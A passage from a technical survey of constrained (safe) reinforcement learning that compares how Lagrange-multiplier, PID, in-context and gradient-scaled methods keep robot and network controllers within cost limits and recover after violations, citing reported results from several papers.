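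The same idea could help after some changes in deployment. In the 240-cycle test, ATTUNE kept its old multiplier when the operator changed the target, although its table already listed a suitable value for the new target. Switching to that value would probably have avoided most of the 18 to 19 cycles. This works only for changes that the controller knows about. It can respond to an unannounced change in traffic only after the change affects the measured cost.

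Uslu and colleagues also prove that once the multipliers are near their best values, the probability of a large excursion before they improve again falls exponentially with the excursion's size. The proof assumes steady conditions and a well-behaved relationship between the multipliers and the gap, so it covers relapses caused by noise but not those caused by a new change in the environment.

### Giving the policy a threshold instead

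A policy can also take the cost threshold as an input, so an operator who wants less risk can enter a lower number. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes such a policy, trained on recorded data. Its actual cost followed the requested threshold closely and leveled off when the request exceeded the highest cost in the data.

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected training data at cost thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 and tested the policy at thirteen thresholds from 10 to 70. The policy's average excess cost was between 0.2 and 3.1 on five simulated robot tasks. Two standard algorithms that received the threshold as an extra observation had excess costs between 2.8 and 23.7.

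These tests changed the request but not the environment. If a slippery floor causes a robot to incur a cost of 40 when the operator requests 25, repeating the request won't help. The operator has to request less than 25, which amounts to feedback. Ko and colleagues built both versions for their mobile network. In one, the threshold input stayed fixed. In the other, it fell after each cycle by 0.156 times the excess over the target, or rose by the same fraction of the shortfall. The table shows how many cases ended within 0.005 of the target:

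| Test | Cases | Multiplier, updated | Multiplier, fixed | Threshold input, updated | Threshold input, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original partner, three targets | 15 | 15 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Loads of 50, 75 and 100 users | 15 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Partner from another training run | 20 | 20 | 6 | 20 | 11 |

Feedback mattered much more than the choice of input. The updated multiplier's six misses in the load test were all below the target, so they were not violations. At equal service levels, the multiplier version saved about half a percentage point more energy. A threshold is easier for an operator to interpret, which may justify giving up that extra saving.

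### When the multiplier reaches its limit

Feedback fails when even the most cautious behavior the policy has learned costs too much. Ko and colleagues increased the load to 125 and 150 users, beyond the 100 used in training. The multiplier rose to its upper limit, and the cost stayed far above the target of 0.05:

| Controller | Cost with 125 users | Cost with 150 users |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 0.158 | 0.328 |
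| Updated threshold input | 0.126 | 0.292 |
| Updated multiplier | 0.107 | 0.276 |
| Older controller that stops switching cells off in heavy traffic | 0.092 | 0.243 |

Even a network with every cell switched on exceeded the target at these loads, so no controller could have recovered. The traffic rule still did better than any of the learned adjustments. It also responds directly to traffic, so it doesn't have to wait for a cycle of bad service.

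This condition is called *saturation*. Ko and colleagues prove, for step sizes that shrink over time, that if the cost at the upper limit is still above the target, λ settles at that limit and the excess remains. If an operator sees λ stay at its upper limit while the cost stays too high, waiting longer won't help, and the operator needs a different mechanism or a retrained policy. Raising the limit may not help either, because the policy has never trained with larger values of λ.

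One benefit of an upper limit is that λ can't keep growing throughout an overload and then take a long time to come down. The lower limit matters for safety in a similar way. With only 50 users, λ fell to its lower limit in 24 of 25 runs. If it had kept falling, the policy would have been even less cautious when traffic next surged. The original additive update has a lower limit of zero, which, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note, restricts how much good behavior can offset later violations.

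A multiplier can also saturate while the measured cost stays below its threshold. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues ran their buildings with and without a step in which each building averages its multiplier with those of its neighbors. Without averaging, the multipliers of the two buildings with the highest demand reached the limit of 15. Total grid use stayed below its threshold only because the buildings kept postponing their demand, so an operator who watched only grid use would not have noticed the saturation.

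### Aiming below the threshold

Like the exponential barrier rule, the multiplier update brings the expected cost closer to its target without reaching it, and the same remedy works, which is to set the target stricter than the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05, a change in traffic raises the expected cost to 0.09, and αa is 0.2. If the controller aims at exactly 0.05, the expected cost is still 0.054 after ten cycles. With a target of 0.048, it is within the threshold after 14 cycles, and with a target of 0.045, after 10.

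A margin also absorbs small tracking errors. Of the 20 new pairs in the test by Ko and colleagues, three exceeded the threshold of 0.05 by up to 0.0007. Lowering the target to 0.048 brought all 20 within the threshold. However, judging by their single-target policies at different cost levels, a margin of 0.005 would reduce energy savings by about 1.5 percentage points.

Some update rules need a margin for a different reason. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) simulates five robots patrolling six zones, each of which needs a robot present for a set share of the time. Every robot keeps its own copy of the six multipliers and updates it from messages that may arrive late or not at all. To stop the resulting errors from accumulating, each robot reduces the values in its copy by a fraction f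 at every update.

This forgetting creates a persistent shortfall, because the multiplier loses value at every update and can stay level only if new shortfalls replace what it loses. Agorio and colleagues prove that the long-run share of time in each zone is at most √(fM) below its requirement, where M is the number of zones. They used f = 0.01 and six zones, for a possible shortfall of 0.24. Two of the zones required shares of only 0.1 and 0.2, so the bound would hold for them even if no time were spent there.

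Raising every requirement by √(fM) restores the guarantee, but the robots would then have to cover the zone with the highest requirement 84 percent of the time instead of 60. Without this increase, the robots still met all six original requirements in each of five simulated runs of 40,000 steps, so an operator who tested the system first could have chosen a much smaller margin than the theorem requires.

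## Policies that adapt from their record of past costs

A Lagrange multiplier reduces an episode's costs to one number, which can make a robot more cautious but contains no information about where the hazards are. In simulated deployments on unfamiliar tasks, a policy that received its full record of states, actions, rewards and costs could avoid the exact spot where it incurred a cost in the last episode, even though its weights stayed fixed.

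### Learning from a record with fixed weights

Researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary learning algorithms on many tasks and saved each run's full learning history. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next action in those histories. Actions late in a history are better than early ones, so the transformer can predict them accurately only if it reproduces the improvement. On a new task, it improves from episode to episode without weight updates.

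Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added costs. The policy runs for K episodes on a task it has never seen, and C_k is the total cost of episode k. The problem is:

maximize the expected total reward over all K episodes, subject to E[C_k] ≤ d for every k

The limit applies to each episode separately, so a low cost in the tenth episode can't offset a high cost in the first. It applies even to the first episode, when the record is still empty.

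Their benchmark has five tasks:

- **DarkRoom** is a grid of 9 by 9 cells with an invisible goal and 25 invisible obstacles. The robot observes only its own position, and each step onto an obstacle adds a cost of 1.
- **Point and Car** are navigation tasks for two wheeled robots without the sensors that would normally detect goals and hazards.
- **HalfCheetah and Ant** are running tasks for a two-legged and a four-legged robot. Running faster than a hidden speed limit adds to the cost.

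In DarkRoom, Point and Car, goals and obstacles cluster near the center during training and near the edge in the tests. When DarkRoom positions are sampled, a cell four squares from the center is weighted about a seventh as heavily as the center cell in training and about seven times as heavily in the tests. The running tasks are easier in this respect because their test speed limits are new but come from the same range as in training.

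### Training a policy to keep every episode within its limit

Moeini and colleagues call their training method SCARED. They decided against a separate multiplier for each episode, because that would fix the number of episodes in advance and the later multipliers would get fewer updates. A single ordinary multiplier has a different problem, which is that it also penalizes episodes that already comply. SCARED therefore uses one multiplier but applies it only to the excess:

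total reward − λ · Σ max(0, E[C_k] − d)

Training raises λ in proportion to the excess of the worst episode, and lowers it only when every episode is below d.

This removes the oscillation from the example with two routes. Up to a 30 percent share of straight driving, there is no excess and no penalty. Beyond that, each extra percentage point adds 0.06 to the reward and 0.5λ to the penalty, so for any λ above 0.12 the best choice is exactly 30 percent. Moeini and colleagues prove more generally that, under standard assumptions, the points where their procedure settles are the best compliant policies. They don't prove that training reaches such a point.

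Their implementation is stricter than the theory because it penalizes every training episode whose actual cost exceeded the threshold. It would penalize the robot for each straight drive, even if the robot drove straight in 30 percent of episodes.

The policy does not use a multiplier in deployment. It receives its record and the remaining budget, and it responds to a high-cost episode as it learned to in training. In all five tasks, the average episode cost fell and the reward rose as the record grew. The highest episode cost in a deployment also followed the requested threshold closely, but this figure is an average over many test tasks, so some deployments may still have had an episode well above the threshold.

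The main baseline, *Safe Algorithm Distillation* (Safe AD), trains a transformer on the histories of a Lagrangian algorithm, with a target reward and the remaining budget as extra inputs. Safe AD adapted more slowly than SCARED in DarkRoom. Its cost did not fall in the navigation tasks and rose from episode to episode in Ant.

### Checking actions against the remaining budget

A SCARED policy can still give a high probability to an action that will overspend its budget. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a shield for this case. Four networks take a compressed summary of the record (the "latent" state) and predict how much cost the rest of the episode will bring after each candidate action. The shield uses the highest of the four predictions, Q, and compares it with the remaining budget, B. Apart from some scaling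 factors, it multiplies the action's weight by

exp(−max(0, Q − B))

If B is 2, an action with a Q of 1 keeps its full weight, and an action with a Q of 5 keeps 5 percent of its weight.

The rule remains useful once the budget has run out because the shield can keep the excess small, even though the episode can't return to compliance. B then counts as zero, the two weights become 0.37 and 0.007, and the shield favors the lower-cost action more strongly than before. Recovery RL's critic, by contrast, rates all actions the same once a violation has begun.

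Kwon and colleagues prove that one step after an action, the best available margin between B and Q is at least the action's own margin minus two errors, one in predicting cost and one in predicting the next latent state. These errors add up over an episode, so with 30 steps and a combined error of 0.2 per step, the bound would allow an excess of 6, or more if the shield doesn't always pick the lowest-cost action. In a related check on test runs, the cost predictions were too low on 10 to 30 percent of steps.

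The table compares SCARED's mean episode cost with and without the shield:

| Task | Without shield | With shield | Episodes averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1.66 | 0.87 | All |
| Ant | 1.34 | 0.34 | All |
| HalfCheetah | 1.84 | 0.35 | All |
| Point | 4.00 | 2.99 | From the third |
| Car | 2.95 | 2.37 | From the second |

Reward rose by 46 percent in DarkRoom and 31 percent in Ant, but fell by 39 percent in HalfCheetah. In about a fifth of the HalfCheetah decisions made with budget left, none of the candidate actions passed the shield's check, and sampling more candidates hardly helped. Kwon and colleagues suspect prediction error, which was largest in HalfCheetah.

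The averages for Point and Car leave out the first episodes, in which the shield increased cost. In a separate comparison over a range of thresholds, which averaged over the whole deployment, the shield reduced cost by only 2 percent in Point and 1 percent in Car. The early episodes probably cancel most of the later benefit, which is a serious drawback if the first violation does the damage.

These are also average costs, and most are far below the thresholds, which ranged from 10 to 50 in the navigation tasks. They don't show how many individual episodes exceeded their threshold, or what happened after that.

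### When the record gets too long or out of date

A policy that depends on its record can get worse as the record grows. The navigation policies were trained on records of up to 1,500 steps, or about 20 episodes. Kwon and colleagues ran them for 100 episodes, always supplying only the latest 1,500 steps. In Point, the average cost rose from 1.7 at episode 20 to 11.5 at episode 100, above the strictest thresholds in use. The Car robot reached its goal in about nine out of ten runs at episode 20 and almost never at episode 50.

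In DarkRoom, a policy trained on about 10 episodes had an average cost of 1.1 at episode 10 and 4.7 at episode 50. The task had not changed, so the increase was a failure of the policy alone. For a policy trained on about 50 episodes, the average cost fell from 2.4 to 0.6. An operator could clear the record before it gets too long, but the robot would then have to find the hazards again by hitting them.

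If the task changes, part of the record becomes misleading. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) defines the problem as deciding which past evidence still describes the current environment, and recommends that evaluations report recovery after a change. In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), the map changed without notice after 30 episodes. The transformer's performance dropped, then recovered almost to its earlier level. That experiment measured reward and had no cost limit. The safe in-context tests had one but kept each task fixed, so their violations come from unfamiliar tasks, not from changes during deployment.

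### Adding a multiplier to the record

Safe AD can respond to an episode that exceeds its cost budget only in ways that its training histories contain. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) replaced these histories with ones from a hand-built teacher and added a multiplier that responds to measured cost during deployment. They call the version with the multiplier A-Lag, for "action-level Lagrangian".

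The teacher first searches for the hidden goal or speed limit, taking more risks when it has more budget left, and then exploits what it finds. In the running tasks, for example, it speeds up every 25 steps until it first incurs a cost, then mostly runs at the fastest speed its remaining budget allows.

A-Lag adds one small component to the Safe AD network, a *cost head* that predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action. The cost head trains on the same histories, but its training does not alter the rest of the network. In deployment, A-Lag changes the policy's probability π for each action A to

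π_λ(A) ∝ π(A) · exp(−λ·ĉ(A))

Suppose the policy would go forward with 80 percent probability and sideways with 20 percent, and ĉ is 2 for forward and 0 for sideways. The probability of going forward falls to 64 percent with λ = 0.4 and to 35 percent with λ = 1.

The multiplier starts at zero and changes after every episode:

λ ← λ + λ_max · (C − d)/d_max

Here C is the episode's measured cost, d is the threshold for this deployment, and d_max is the highest threshold used in training. The result must stay between 0 and λ_max. In DarkRoom, λ_max is 1 and d_max is 15. With a threshold of 3, an episode with a cost of 9 raises λ from 0 to 0.4, and two episodes without any cost bring it back to 0.

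As in the mobile network, λ can rise faster than it falls, especially when the threshold is strict. With a DarkRoom threshold of 1, the same excess of 6 raises λ by 0.4, but each episode without cost lowers it by only 0.067, so undoing the rise takes at least six episodes.

### Why a higher multiplier can still mean a higher cost

Differentiating the average predicted cost with respect to λ gives

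d/dλ E[ĉ] = −Var(ĉ)

where the average and the variance run over the actions the policy might take. A variance is never negative, so raising λ never raises the predicted cost of the next step, as long as the record stays the same.

If every action has the same predicted cost, the variance is zero and λ has no effect. This happens when a robot is in the middle of a hazard, where a step in any direction has a cost of 1. A-Lag therefore does not push the robot toward the exit, much like a barrier function that is flat inside the hazard.

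The actual cost of an episode can rise with λ because the cost head predicts cost only one step ahead. Suppose one action clips the corner of a hazard, at a cost of 1, and leads to open floor. Another has no immediate cost but leads into a passage where the robot will incur a cost of 5. A higher λ favors the second action. The formula also does not account for the different record that different actions produce, and the cost head has learned only from actions the teacher took.

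In tests with fixed multipliers on the training tasks, larger values of λ lowered the violation rate in DarkRoom, HalfCheetah and Ant, but in Point and Car the rate went up and down as λ grew.

### What A-Lag changed in the tests

Each test deployment had one unfamiliar task and one randomly drawn threshold, and lasted 50 episodes in DarkRoom (now a larger grid), 20 in Point and Car, and 10 in the running tasks. Kwon and colleagues compared Safe AD, A-Lag with the multiplier held at zero, and the full A-Lag. Each cell lists the three results in that order, averaged over three training runs:

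| Task | Violation rate | Excess cost | Mean cost | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.229 / 0.209 / 0.180 | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.39 | 3.85 / 3.64 / 3.45 | 0.894 / 0.877 / 0.832 |
| Point | 0.139 / 0.139 / 0.137 | 4.20 / 4.24 / 3.88 | 10.04 / 10.20 / 9.69 | 0.173 / 0.156 / 0.164 |
| Car | 0.207 / 0.201 / 0.164 | 5.84 / 5.72 / 3.99 | 14.77 / 14.28 / 11.80 | 0.489 / 0.506 / 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.123 / 0.182 / 0.158 | 2.46 / 2.20 / 1.99 | 3.70 / 3.89 / 3.59 | 206.7 / 220.9 / 218.5 |
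| Ant | 0.356 / 0.210 / 0.184 | 2.17 / 1.56 / 2.23 | 5.55 / 3.54 / 4.08 | 350.9 / 289.0 / 286.4 |

A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost both dropped after the first episode in all five tasks. Its mean cost was also lower than Safe AD's in all five, but its final return was 5 to 7 percent lower in DarkRoom, Point and Car, and 18 percent lower in Ant.

A-Lag with λ at zero has the same training objective for its policy as Safe AD, so the middle figures separate the multiplier's effect from differences between training runs. In Ant, the violation rate is 0.356 for Safe AD, 0.210 for A-Lag with λ at zero, and 0.184 for unmodified A-Lag. The multiplier accounts for only about 15 percent of the improvement and almost none of the lost return. In Car, it accounts for most of the improvement and lowers the return by 9 percent.

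In Ant, Safe AD and A-Lag both have an excess cost of about 2.2, although A-Lag violates its threshold half as often. Excess cost equals the violation rate times the average excess of a violating episode, which is about 6 for Safe AD and 12 for A-Lag. With λ at zero, the average is 7.4. The multiplier made violations in Ant slightly rarer but much larger, which is undesirable if harm grows with the size of the violation.

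Updating the multiplier also helped less than it did in the mobile network. Compared with using a fixed value chosen on training tasks, updating lowered the violation rate by 0.010 in DarkRoom and by about 0.02 in Car and HalfCheetah, made no difference in Point, and raised the rate by 0.010 in Ant. These differences may not come from feedback, since the fixed values were often smaller than those A-Lag typically reached.

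In DarkRoom, training A-Lag on teacher histories with varied thresholds, rather than only the highest threshold, lowered its violation rate by 0.097, while the multiplier lowered it by 0.029. A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD also depends on the training data. When Kwon and colleagues varied the share of histories from a skilled teacher, A-Lag had a lower violation rate than Safe AD in 16 of 25 combinations of task and share.

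### Why the curves don't give a recovery time

Each point on the curve averages over all deployments, including those that never violated their threshold, so the drop after the first episode does not show how many violating deployments recovered within one episode. Suppose 40 of 100 deployments are in violation in episode 1 and 20 in episode 2. The curve is the same whether or not those 20 were among the original 40. If they all were, half of the original violations ended after one episode. If none were, all of the original violations ended and a third of the compliant deployments went into violation.

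At most 20 of the original 40 can still be in violation, so at least half must have recovered. Later in the deployment, the violation rate no longer provides even this bound. If it stays at 0.2, the same fifth of deployments could be failing to recover, or a different fifth could be violating its threshold each time and recovering immediately.

The first episode is also unusual because the policy starts without a record and has to search. In the running tasks, the teacher finds the speed limit by exceeding it, so a policy that imitates the teacher well will have a high cost in the first episode and lower costs afterward. Safe AD, which uses no multiplier, also shows a sharp drop in cost after the first episode in those tasks.

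A conditional analysis would use only deployments that had a violation. For each, it would count the episodes from the start of the violation to the first episode at or below that deployment's threshold, then check for relapses. A survival curve would include violations still in progress at the end, marked as unfinished. This matters most in the running tasks, where only nine episodes follow the first. Results for strict and loose thresholds should stay separate, because a DarkRoom robot with a threshold of 1 has far less room for error than one with a threshold of 15.

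The fairest comparison would start from violations in episode 1. The multiplier is zero then, so A-Lag and the version with λ held at zero follow the same policy, and the same kinds of deployments violate the constraint. Later violations are harder to compare because the multiplier may already have prevented the mild ones. The remaining violations could then take longer to end on average, even if the multiplier speeds up every recovery.

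A simulator allows a cleaner test of how the multiplier λ affects recovery. The experimenter could save the record at the end of a violating episode and run the policy from that point many times, updating λ as usual in half the runs and holding it at zero in the other half. Any difference in recovery time between the two groups would come from λ, and the policy would not need retraining.

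## Recovery when the policy is still learning

If every behavior a policy has learned violates the constraint, adjusting its inputs can't restore compliance, so its weights have to be updated. Most of the evidence on how quickly such updates work comes from simulated training, where violations are usually a side effect of the policy's search for reward. One study covers a system that learns while deployed, but it was also run in simulation.

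### Why the penalty comes late and stays too long

The ordinary update makes the multiplier λ a running total of the amounts by which the cost has exceeded the threshold, so λ is still at its old level when a violation begins. The policy responds only after λ has risen, and then gradually, because each update changes the weights only a little. The multiplier peaks when the cost returns to the threshold, and it can fall only while the cost is below it.

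A simple model gives the timing. Let g be the cost minus the threshold and λ* the multiplier at which the cost would hold steady, and suppose that training lowers the cost by k(λ − λ*) per epoch:

dg/dt = −k(λ − λ*)

dλ/dt = K_I·g

K_I is the step size of the multiplier update. With k = 4 and K_I = 0.01, if the cost jumps to 20 above the threshold while λ equals λ*, then g = 20·cos(0.2t), with t in epochs. The cost reaches the threshold after 7.9 epochs, but λ is then 1 above λ*, so the cost keeps falling until it is 20 below the threshold. It returns to the threshold after 23.6 epochs with λ 1 below λ*, and the next violation lasts 15.7 epochs. In this model the swings never die out. The mobile-network policy avoided them because it had already learned how to behave at each λ and could respond at once.

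In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out that engineers call this update integral control, and that a quarter-cycle lag between cost and penalty is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They saw oscillations or slowly settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments.

A larger step size shortens the cycle. In the model, quadrupling K_I halves the cycle's length. In the experiments of Stooke and colleagues, the oscillations shrank and eventually disappeared as K_I grew, but much of the reward was lost too. When a four-legged robot was trained to press buttons, a K_I of 0.1 made the penalty swing between its extremes, and the robot learned less of the task.

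### Reacting to the current cost and its trend

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the running total, which gives a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

λ = K_P·g + K_I·(sum of past g) + K_D·(latest rise in cost)

Neither λ nor the sum may go below zero, and the last term counts only increases.

The proportional term, K_P·g, acts as soon as there is an excess and vanishes with it. With K_P = 0.1 in the model, λ starts 2 above λ* instead of level with it, and the solution becomes

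g = (20 − 4t)·e^(−0.2t)

The cost falls to the threshold after 5 epochs, dips at most 2.7 below it and does not exceed it again. The multiplier λ falls from the start of this recovery, while the cost is still above the threshold. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) describes the same pattern, in which the multiplier rises faster than under the ordinary update when the violation is large and falls earlier as the constraint comes close to being met.

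The derivative term slows a rising cost, even before a violation. With K_D = 0.25 in the model, a cost that would have risen by 4 per epoch rises by 2. On the button task, this term removed the overshoot and made the cost approach its limit more slowly, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

Adding the proportional term reduced the total excess cost over training on all four tasks that Stooke and colleagues examined closely, for every K_I below 0.1. Later results are mixed. The *Case Study* from the developers of OmniSafe, a widely used software library, shows much smaller extremes with PID control. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between a PID method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after a lot of tuning. On the Car robot's goal task, the PID method's mean cost was slightly lower (13.7 against 16.7), but its 99th percentile was higher (83 against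 64). *LOCU* (2026) reports that, with several constraints at once, PID multipliers held the cost near its limits only in a narrow range of settings.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, also blame sensitivity to these settings. Their controller estimates whatever is pushing the cost up and cancels it. Its target starts at the current cost and falls gradually to the threshold, which allows some early violation in order to avoid overshoot. On a race-car task, the cost exceeded the threshold in 81 percent of training with the ordinary update, 72 percent with PID control and 47 percent with the new controller. But the new controller is also sensitive to its settings, and raising one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20 to 70 percent.

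Another option is to drop the running total. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute λ afresh from each batch. If every episode in a batch had the same cost C, their default settings would give

λ = 0.1·(2C − d)

up to a cap of 10. With d = 25, the penalty starts at a cost of 12.5 and is already 2.5 at the threshold. On the Ant running task, the share of training updates in violation fell from 38.7 percent with PPO-Lag, the ordinary Lagrangian method, to 6.7 percent. On the two-legged Walker2d it fell from 41.7 to 13.0 percent.

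Yu and colleagues also report how often the cost crossed the threshold, which allows a rough estimate of recovery time. If the count includes crossings in both directions, each violation accounts for two. On that assumption, the average violation on Ant lasted about 15 updates with PPO-Lag and 4 with the new method, and on Walker2d about 9 and 6.5. Part of the improvement comes from staying further below the threshold, but a fixed penalty that also starts at half the threshold still left Ant in violation for 24.8 percent of updates.

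### The shortest step back to the threshold

PID control uses the size and trend of the excess, but not how strongly the cost responds to a change in the policy. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) build that in. Write θ for the policy's weights and ∇g for the gradient of the excess, which gives the effect of each weight on the expected cost. For a small change Δ in the weights,

g(θ + Δ) ≈ g(θ) + ∇g·Δ

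Only the part of Δ that lies along ∇g changes the cost, so the shortest step that removes the excess points directly against ∇g. A step of length s in that direction lowers the cost by s·‖∇g‖, where ‖∇g‖ is the gradient's length, or norm. Setting this equal to g gives s = g/‖∇g‖, and the step is

Δ = −g·∇g/‖∇g‖²

For an excess of 10, the step has length 5 where the cost is flatter (gradient norm 2) and length 1 where it is steeper (gradient norm 10). Gradients estimated from samples are noisy, so CSPO sizes the step to remove only a fraction α of the excess.

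Instead of taking this step directly, the algorithm adds a penalty of (α/2)·w·g² to the training objective whenever g is positive, with w equal to about 1/‖∇g‖². It treats w as a constant during each update, so the gradient of this penalty is αwg·∇g. The ordinary penalty contributes λ·∇g, and the sum is

(λ + αwg)·∇g

The expression in parentheses is the *effective multiplier*. With g = 10 and α = 0.3, the added term is 0.75 at a gradient norm of 2 and 0.03 at a norm of 10. It applies from the first batch that violates the threshold until the cost is back within the threshold, while λ keeps accumulating. Since the added term is zero for every compliant policy, it doesn't change the solutions of the original problem.

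An added term of 0.03 is enough in the steep region because it multiplies a longer gradient there and the cost responds more strongly to each step. The added term lowers the cost by αg = 3 per unit of step size in both regions. A fixed multiplier would lower the cost 25 times as fast in the steep region as in the flat one, which is how ordinary updates overshoot.

Meanwhile, the same training step also pursues reward, which can raise the cost by up to ‖∇R‖·‖∇g‖ per unit of step size, where ∇R is the gradient of the reward objective. The added term is therefore certain to win only if

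g > ‖∇R‖·‖∇g‖/α

Belouadah and colleagues prove a version of this condition for small steps. If ‖∇R‖ is 0.6 and α is 0.3, the excess is guaranteed to shrink when it is above 4 in the flat region or above 20 in the steep one. An excess of 10 will therefore shrink in the flat region, but in the steep region it may not shrink until λ increases.

### Recovery times on nine tasks

Belouadah and colleagues trained policies on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five random seeds per task. In four tasks, the Car robot or the simpler Point robot drives to goals or presses buttons among hazards. In the other five, a simulated body such as Ant has to move forward without going too fast.

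The table gives the mean time to safety in epochs for CSPO, PPO-Lag, a PID method and APPO. APPO also reacts to the current excess but doesn't scale its reaction by the gradient. The last two columns give the number of epochs in violation, out of 500.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PID | PPO-Lag | Epochs in violation, CSPO | Epochs in violation, PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 66 | 112 |
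| Point, buttons | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 104 | 83 |
| Car, goal | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 117 | 141 |
| Car, buttons | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 116 | 214 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 123 | 122 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 101 | 140 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 26.3 | 40 | 110 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 20.7 | 13 | 83 |
| Swimmer | 4.4 | 5.2 | 12.8 | 8.7 | 20 | 28 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lag and the PID method on every task. APPO was even faster on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, and was within an epoch of CSPO on most of the other tasks. Most of the gain over PPO-Lag therefore seems to come from reacting to the current excess, and less from scaling by the gradient. Running CSPO with w fixed at 1 would test this more cleanly, since APPO also differs in other ways, such as starting its extra penalty slightly before the threshold. *Augmented Lagrangian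 Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar immediate feedback to stabilize a network that assigns each state its own multiplier.

The scaling may matter more for reward. CSPO ended with a higher return than APPO on Ant (3,232 against 2,961) and Hopper (1,692 against 1,230), and slightly higher on the Point robot's goal task (23.8 against 23.1). On the Car robot's goal task, the PID method recovered a little faster than PPO-Lag, but its final return was 6.2, compared with 27.7 for PPO-Lag and 27.1 for CSPO. (PPO-Lag's final cost there was 26.8, so it ended in violation.)

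To see how the gradient affects recovery, Belouadah and colleagues compared violations in the flattest and steepest 30 percent of cases on three tasks:

| Task | Time to safety, flat | Time to safety, steep |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.63 | 5.25 |
| Humanoid | 2.33 | 6.17 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.19 | 7.45 |

They attribute the slower recovery in steep regions to CSPO's caution there, which protects reward. That fits the condition above, under which reward-seeking can more easily outweigh the correction where the gradient is large. But violations in steep regions may also have started out larger, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

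### Shorter violations, but more of them

On Ant, CSPO recovered almost three times as fast as PPO-Lag but spent as many epochs in violation. Dividing the epochs in violation by the mean time to safety gives a rough count of separate violations, about 24 for CSPO and 9 for PPO-Lag. By the same estimate, CSPO had more separate violations than PPO-Lag on all nine tasks. On the Point robot's button task, it also spent more epochs in violation than PPO-Lag.

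Some of these relapses are probably harmless noise, since CSPO's final cost on most tasks was just below the limit, between 23 and 25. Such brief violations also lower the mean time to safety. Whether many short violations are better than a few long ones depends on the harm. An overheating motor can cool down between short violations, but a quick recovery doesn't help a pedestrian who has already been hit.

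In a test on the Point robot's goal task, a larger fraction α brought the cost back within the limit sooner but temporarily held the reward down. With α = 0, CSPO is the same as PPO-Lag. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.3 for the driving tasks and 0.85 for the speed-limited tasks, where they expect sudden, large violations.

Another version sets α to the amount by which cost exceeds the limit d, divided by d and capped at 1. With d = 25, a cost of 30 gives α = 0.2 and a cost of 50 or more gives α = 1. This version controlled costs about as well as a fixed α but did not consistently improve reward. However, the engineer does not have to choose α for a task whose violations are hard to predict.

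### What would have to hold in deployment

These figures are all in training epochs. CSPO's 4.2 epochs on the Car robot's goal task correspond to 84 episodes, or 84,000 steps. A robot that acts ten times per second would need 2.3 hours to take that many steps, and its average cost would exceed the limit throughout.

The result would carry over to deployment only if the robot kept learning there, with a reliable cost measurement and enough fresh experience for each update, and if a compliant policy had weights close to the current ones. In training, a violation typically follows a small update to a policy that was compliant or nearly so, and a small step can undo it. If the floor becomes slippery, the cost rises without any change in the weights, and the nearest compliant weights may be far away. The shortest-step formula relies on a linear approximation, so over a long distance it gives only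 an initial direction.

The gradient estimate would also have to be accurate. Belouadah and colleagues name noisy gradients as a limitation, especially when costs are rare or change abruptly. If the estimated norm is half the true one, w is four times too large. CSPO limits w to a fixed range and averages it over time. After a sudden change, though, both that average and the network that predicts future costs, from which CSPO computes the gradient, would still partly reflect the old conditions.

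### Learning which controller to use

A system that learns in use can avoid some of these difficulties if it only chooses among existing controllers. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) tested this on a simulated building in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*. Each day, a supervisor program receives the weather forecast and picks one of eight thermostat schedules. It tries to save energy while keeping the expected discomfort within a budget b. Discomfort is measured in kelvin-hours, so a room 2 degrees too cold for 5 hours uses up a budget of 10 kelvin-hours.

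Each day is one round:

1. Two regression models predict the energy use and discomfort of every schedule.
2. The supervisor scores each schedule as predicted energy use plus μ times predicted discomfort, and gives the lowest score the highest probability. Any other schedule gets a probability of 1/(8 + γ·gap), where the gap is its distance from the lowest score. With γ = 100 and a gap of 0.1, that is 5.6 percent, so the supervisor keeps gathering data on schedules it currently thinks are worse.
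3. It sets μ to the smallest value that brings the predicted average discomfort of this mixture within the budget, or to zero if the budget is met without a penalty.
4. It runs the chosen schedule for the day and updates both models with the result.

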